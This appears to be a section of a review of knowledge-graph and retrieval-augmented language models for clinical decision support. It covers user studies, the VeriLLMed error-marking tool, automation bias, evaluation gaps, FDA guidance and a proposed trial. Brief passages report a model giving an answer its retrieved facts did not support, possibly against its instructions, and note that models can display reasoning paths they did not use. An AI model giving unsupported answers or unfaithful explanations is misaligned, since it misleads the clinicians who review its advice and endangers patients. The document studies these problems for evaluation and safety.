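Another problem is that doctors who are confident but wrong may not consult the model. In the malaria case, seven doctors trusted their own judgement enough not to consult it, but only four doctors diagnosed malaria, so at least three of the seven were wrong. The model couldn't have helped them because its graph lacked malaria, and its response to the three doctors who did consult it correctly indicated that it had no information. But even a complete graph can't help doctors who don't consult it. A rule that runs on every prescription avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on a doctor asking a question.

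Some doctors also didn't know what to ask, and others found the answers too long. Several worried that clinicians would gradually trust such tools more than their own reasoning.

The study can't show whether graph paths help doctors, because the doctors never saw any. The screen had a box for questions and displayed the answers as text. In a separate test of ten questions, the model correctly named the gene behind PHP, but the retrieved facts didn't support its answer. It may have used knowledge from its training despite its instructions, and a doctor looking at the screen could not have noticed that the answer lacked support.

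### Showing paths to developers

*VeriLLMed* does display paths, but to developers of medical models and not to doctors. It marks three kinds of error where a model's stated reasoning departs from the graph:

- The model leaves out a fact that supports the correct diagnosis and not the one it chose.
- It links two things that the graph doesn't connect.
- It moves from something that can lead to the correct diagnosis to something that cannot.

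The tool's developers tried it on GPT-5 mini's answers to 530 diagnostic questions from MedQA. The model got 81.5 per cent right. One user noticed that it tended to infer an infection from fever and other general symptoms, even when the patient had an inflammatory disease. He added examples of such cases to the prompt, and accuracy rose to 84.3 per cent. Another user noticed that the model too often took itching as a sign of skin disease, and similar examples raised accuracy to 85.5 per cent.

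These gains amount to about 15 and 21 questions. Both users had taken part in designing the tool, and nobody tested whether randomly chosen examples would have helped as much. The paper says these were not controlled studies. Six other AI researchers and students tried the tool in an online session and liked it, particularly the comparison of wrong reasoning with reference reasoning. Two of them thought developers would struggle with some of the medical terms.

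A gap in the graph can make the tool mark a correct step as an error. The tool can also miss bad steps, because it accepts a link between two things if any chain of permitted relations, however long, connects them. And the reasoning a model writes down may not be what determined its answer. The tool is therefore best for finding patterns worth investigating, which a developer has to confirm by changing the prompt or the model and testing again.

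### Accepting bad advice

People tend to rely too much on suggestions from automated systems, which researchers call automation bias. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, describes two kinds of resulting error in its webinar slides, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026). Someone may follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or fail to act because the system didn't prompt them (an error of omission).

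Hybrid systems could lead doctors to accept wrong advice, since a true but irrelevant path through the knowledge graph can make it look sound. They could also lead doctors to miss a danger, since a doctor may take the absence of an alert as a sign of safety.

Average accuracy can hide this. Suppose clinicians judge 100 pieces of advice, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong, first without explanations and then, on a similar set, with them:

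| Invented example | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 60 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 14 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Correct judgements | 74 of 100 | 82 of 100 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 6 | 14 |

The explanations raise accuracy by eight points, but they also more than double the amount of wrong advice that people fail to catch. They make people more trusting but no better at spotting errors. Patients are worse off if the wrong advice harms them more than the right advice helps.

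The user studies of graph-based systems described so far leave this question open. TxGNN's expert study didn't report how often the experts rejected wrong predictions. Saidu and Wall report that their model gave no misleading advice in the two PHP cases, so the doctors had none to reject.

### What researchers usually test

Few studies observe users. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 157 healthcare studies of RAG published or posted between January 2024 and May 2026.

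| What the studies reported | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| Offline tests only | 140 of 157 (89.2%) |
| A pilot or study with users | 17 of 157 (10.8%) |
| A formal safety evaluation | 45 of 157 (28.7%) |
| A separate test of retrieval | 47 of 157 (29.9%) |
| A check that the evidence supports the answer | 41 of 157 (26.1%) |
| GraphRAG: a test of the final output | 27 of 27 |
| GraphRAG: a test of intermediate artifacts, such as paths | 11 of 27 |
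| GraphRAG: a test of how well the graph was built | 6 of 27 |

Of the 157 studies, only two were prospective clinical studies, which follow a system's use in care as it happens, and three reported on systems in routine use.

Developers often choose a graph because they expect it to make answers traceable and interpretable, but 16 of the 27 GraphRAG studies didn't evaluate the paths or other graph material that the system retrieved. Zhao and colleagues point out that a score for the final answer doesn't test those advantages. It also doesn't show whether an error came from the graph, the retrieval program or the model.

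The 45 safety evaluations offer limited reassurance because only ten of them, or about 6 per cent of all the studies, mainly measured specific problems such as missed contraindications or dangerous delays in triage. Another 22 mainly used general ratings of safety or harm. Human ratings are also hard to interpret without knowing how far the raters agreed, and only 26 of the 94 studies that used human evaluation reported this.

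The review counts what studies reported but doesn't assess the quality of that work. Its search required terms related to evaluation, so it was less likely to find studies with little evaluation, and the true shares may be lower.

The same is true of AI agents, systems in which a model works through several steps and can use outside tools. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 223 studies and found that most research still uses benchmarks and controlled settings.

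### A commercial graph for AI agents

Companies are already selling parts of such systems. IMO Health (2026), a US company that supplies clinical terminology, announced in April 2026 that developers could connect AI agents directly to its knowledge graph. Agents can reach the graph through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for models to call outside tools, or developers can query it with the query language GraphQL.

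The company says that over 90 per cent of US clinicians use its terminology, and that the graph handles 12 billion searches a year for more than 4,500 healthcare organisations. Such wide use suggests that the vocabulary matches how American doctors write, which should help with entity linking. But these figures are for an established product for looking up terms, and they don't show that an AI agent makes fewer mistakes with the graph than without it. In its announcement, the company promises accuracy, explainability and safety but gives no results for any of them.

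The first version also covers less than the word "graph" may suggest. It offers access to modifiers, the hierarchy of terms and some metadata. The company plans to add more clinical areas and relationships between code sets. The announcement doesn't mention drug interactions, so a hospital that wanted an agent to catch the warfarin problem would probably need another source for the triples about CYP2C9.

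A buyer could learn more from a small test on the hospital's own records, in which the same agent answers the same questions with the graph, without it, and with an ordinary search of a terminology list. The test should also record how often the agent queries the graph, because a model with access to a tool doesn't always use it.

### What the FDA asks for

Since 2016, US law has exempted some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. The agency published this guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January. It isn't legally binding, but it tells developers what the FDA is likely to accept. To qualify, software must meet four conditions:

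- It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory tests and monitors.
- It works with medical information, such as a patient's diagnoses or published guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decision and doesn't replace or direct their judgement.
- It lets the professional review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

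Software that fails a condition is still legal, but it counts as a device, which the FDA can regulate. The agency chooses not to enforce its requirements in some cases. For example, software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options normally fails the condition about judgement, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce its requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

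The FDA includes drug interaction alerts among its examples of software that can qualify. An alarm for sepsis doesn't qualify, partly because a doctor has too little time to review the reasons before acting. The FDA used to consider urgency under the condition about supporting a decision, but now considers it under the condition about independent review. The law firm Covington points out in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the agency still hasn't said when a decision is "time critical". An alert about warfarin and fluconazole could be routine in a clinic but urgent in an emergency department.

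Strict enforcement may conflict with the exemption. A program that notifies a pharmacist of a drug interaction fits the FDA's example well. One that holds the prescription until the pharmacist releases it goes further, and one that blocks an order with no override arguably directs the professional's judgement. A hospital may still want the block, for instance to prevent vincristine from being injected into the spinal fluid, but the software could then count as a device.

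How developers build a graph also affects whether it meets the FDA's expectations. The agency expects information other than patient data to be "independently verified and validated as accurate", and not to omit anything important. Curated drug labels or guidelines fit this description. A graph that a language model extracted from abstracts would be much harder to defend, because experts can check only a sample of it.

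The exemption covers only software for professionals. A product that advises patients directly, like the question-answering systems in the Mayo Clinic comparison, would count as a device. The FDA may decide not to enforce its requirements for some of these products as well.

### Whether a displayed path is enough

The FDA doesn't require a particular kind of explanation, and developers can propose their own. The table compares the main recommendations for independent review with the path from fluconazole through CYP2C9 and warfarin to bleeding.

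| What the FDA recommends | Whether the path provides it |
|---|---|
| The software's purpose, users and patients | No |
| The patient data it needs, and their required quality | No |
| A plain description of the method, its data and its results in clinical studies | No |
| Missing or unexpected data for this patient | Only if the program adds a warning |
| Identified sources, such as a guideline with its date | Only if the graph stores provenance |
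| How the logic applied to this patient | Yes for a rule, uncertain for a language model |

The last two recommendations come from the full text in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of the document. The FDA gives matching a patient's data to the criteria in a guideline as an example of showing the logic. The warfarin rule can easily do this by showing that the patient's medicine list contains warfarin, that the doctor has prescribed fluconazole, and that no clotting test is booked.

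A language model can display the same path without having used it. Before claiming that doctors can review the model's reasons, a developer should therefore test whether removing or replacing links changes its answers. If most answers stay the same, the developer should label the path on the screen as supporting evidence, not as the reason for the advice.

The FDA warns against information overload and recommends showing the most important information first, with the rest available on request. The warfarin alert could start with one sentence about bleeding, followed by the path and the date of the medicine list, then links to the sources. The agency adds that developers may sometimes need usability tests to find out whether professionals can review the basis of the advice.

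The European Union's AI Act has similar aims for systems that it classes as high-risk. Their makers will have to ensure that users can interpret the output, and the people overseeing a system must be able to override it and be aware of automation bias. A path through the knowledge graph can help users interpret the output, but the system's design and the hospital's procedures must allow staff to override it, and staff need training to recognise automation bias.

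### A trial that could settle the question

A useful trial would show doctors and pharmacists the same advice with different kinds of support. Suppose each participant reviews 48 simulated prescriptions, 12 in each of these conditions:

1. The model's advice alone.
2. The advice with passages from drug labels and guidelines.
3. The advice with paths from a graph, written out in words.
4. The advice with the result of a rule checker, which either raises an alert and gives its reason or states that it found no violation.

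Participants would fall into four groups, so that every prescription appears in every condition but nobody sees the same one twice. This avoids the practice effect in Saidu and Wall's study. The text passages and the paths should take about the same time to read. Pharmacists who don't use the graph would decide in advance which advice is wrong. Otherwise, a fact missing from the graph could also be missing from the reference answers.

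A third of the advice would be wrong, or four prescriptions in each condition. That is more than a good model would produce, but with fewer errors the trial would need many more people. The four errors should differ in how easily the graph can reveal them:

| What is wrong with the advice | What the paths show | What the checker does |
|---|---|---|
| It ignores an interaction in the graph | A path that contradicts the advice | Raises an alert |
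| It relies on a true but irrelevant fact | Only the irrelevant path | Raises an alert |
| It ignores an interaction that the graph lacks | Nothing about the interaction | Finds no violation |
| The medicine list omits a drug the patient mentioned in a note | Nothing about that drug | Finds no violation |

The last two errors matter most for safety because they test whether people become less careful when a path looks harmless or the checker finds no problem. A trial that included only errors the graph can detect would make both the paths and the checker look better than they are.

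The main result would be the share of wrong advice that participants accept. The researchers should also record how often participants reject correct advice, how serious the remaining errors are, and how long each decision takes. A fifth condition without advice would show whether the model helps.

The number of participants depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. For a comparison of two conditions, the approximate number of judgements about wrong advice needed in each is:

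*n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²*

*p₁* and *p₂* are the shares of wrong advice that people accept in the two conditions. The factor 7.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If people accept 40 per cent of wrong advice from the model alone and 25 per cent with paths, *n* is about 149. With four such judgements per person in each condition, the trial needs 38 people. Comparing each of the three kinds of support with the model alone, with a correction for three comparisons, raises this to about 50 people. These figures assume that the judgements are independent, so a statistician would have to adjust them for differences between people and between cases.

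Keeping the advice the same isolates the effect of what people see. It can't show whether a graph also improves the advice, so a second trial should let each system write its own answers. The prescriptions should still be simulated, since deliberately giving wrong advice about real patients would be unethical.

A hospital trial could follow. The system would first run in the background without showing its alerts, so that pharmacists could check how many were right. The hospital could then introduce it on randomly chosen wards and compare how many unsafe prescriptions reached patients there and on the other wards. Serious bleeding from a single interaction is too rare to be the main outcome unless the trial is very large. Zhao and colleagues suggest that researchers define safety incidents and the triggers for acting on them before such a study begins.

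They also recommend that hospitals track versions and recheck retrieval once a system is in routine use. A hospital can't repeat a trial after every update to the graph or the model, but it can rerun the simulated prescriptions and investigate any error that the old version caught and the new one misses.
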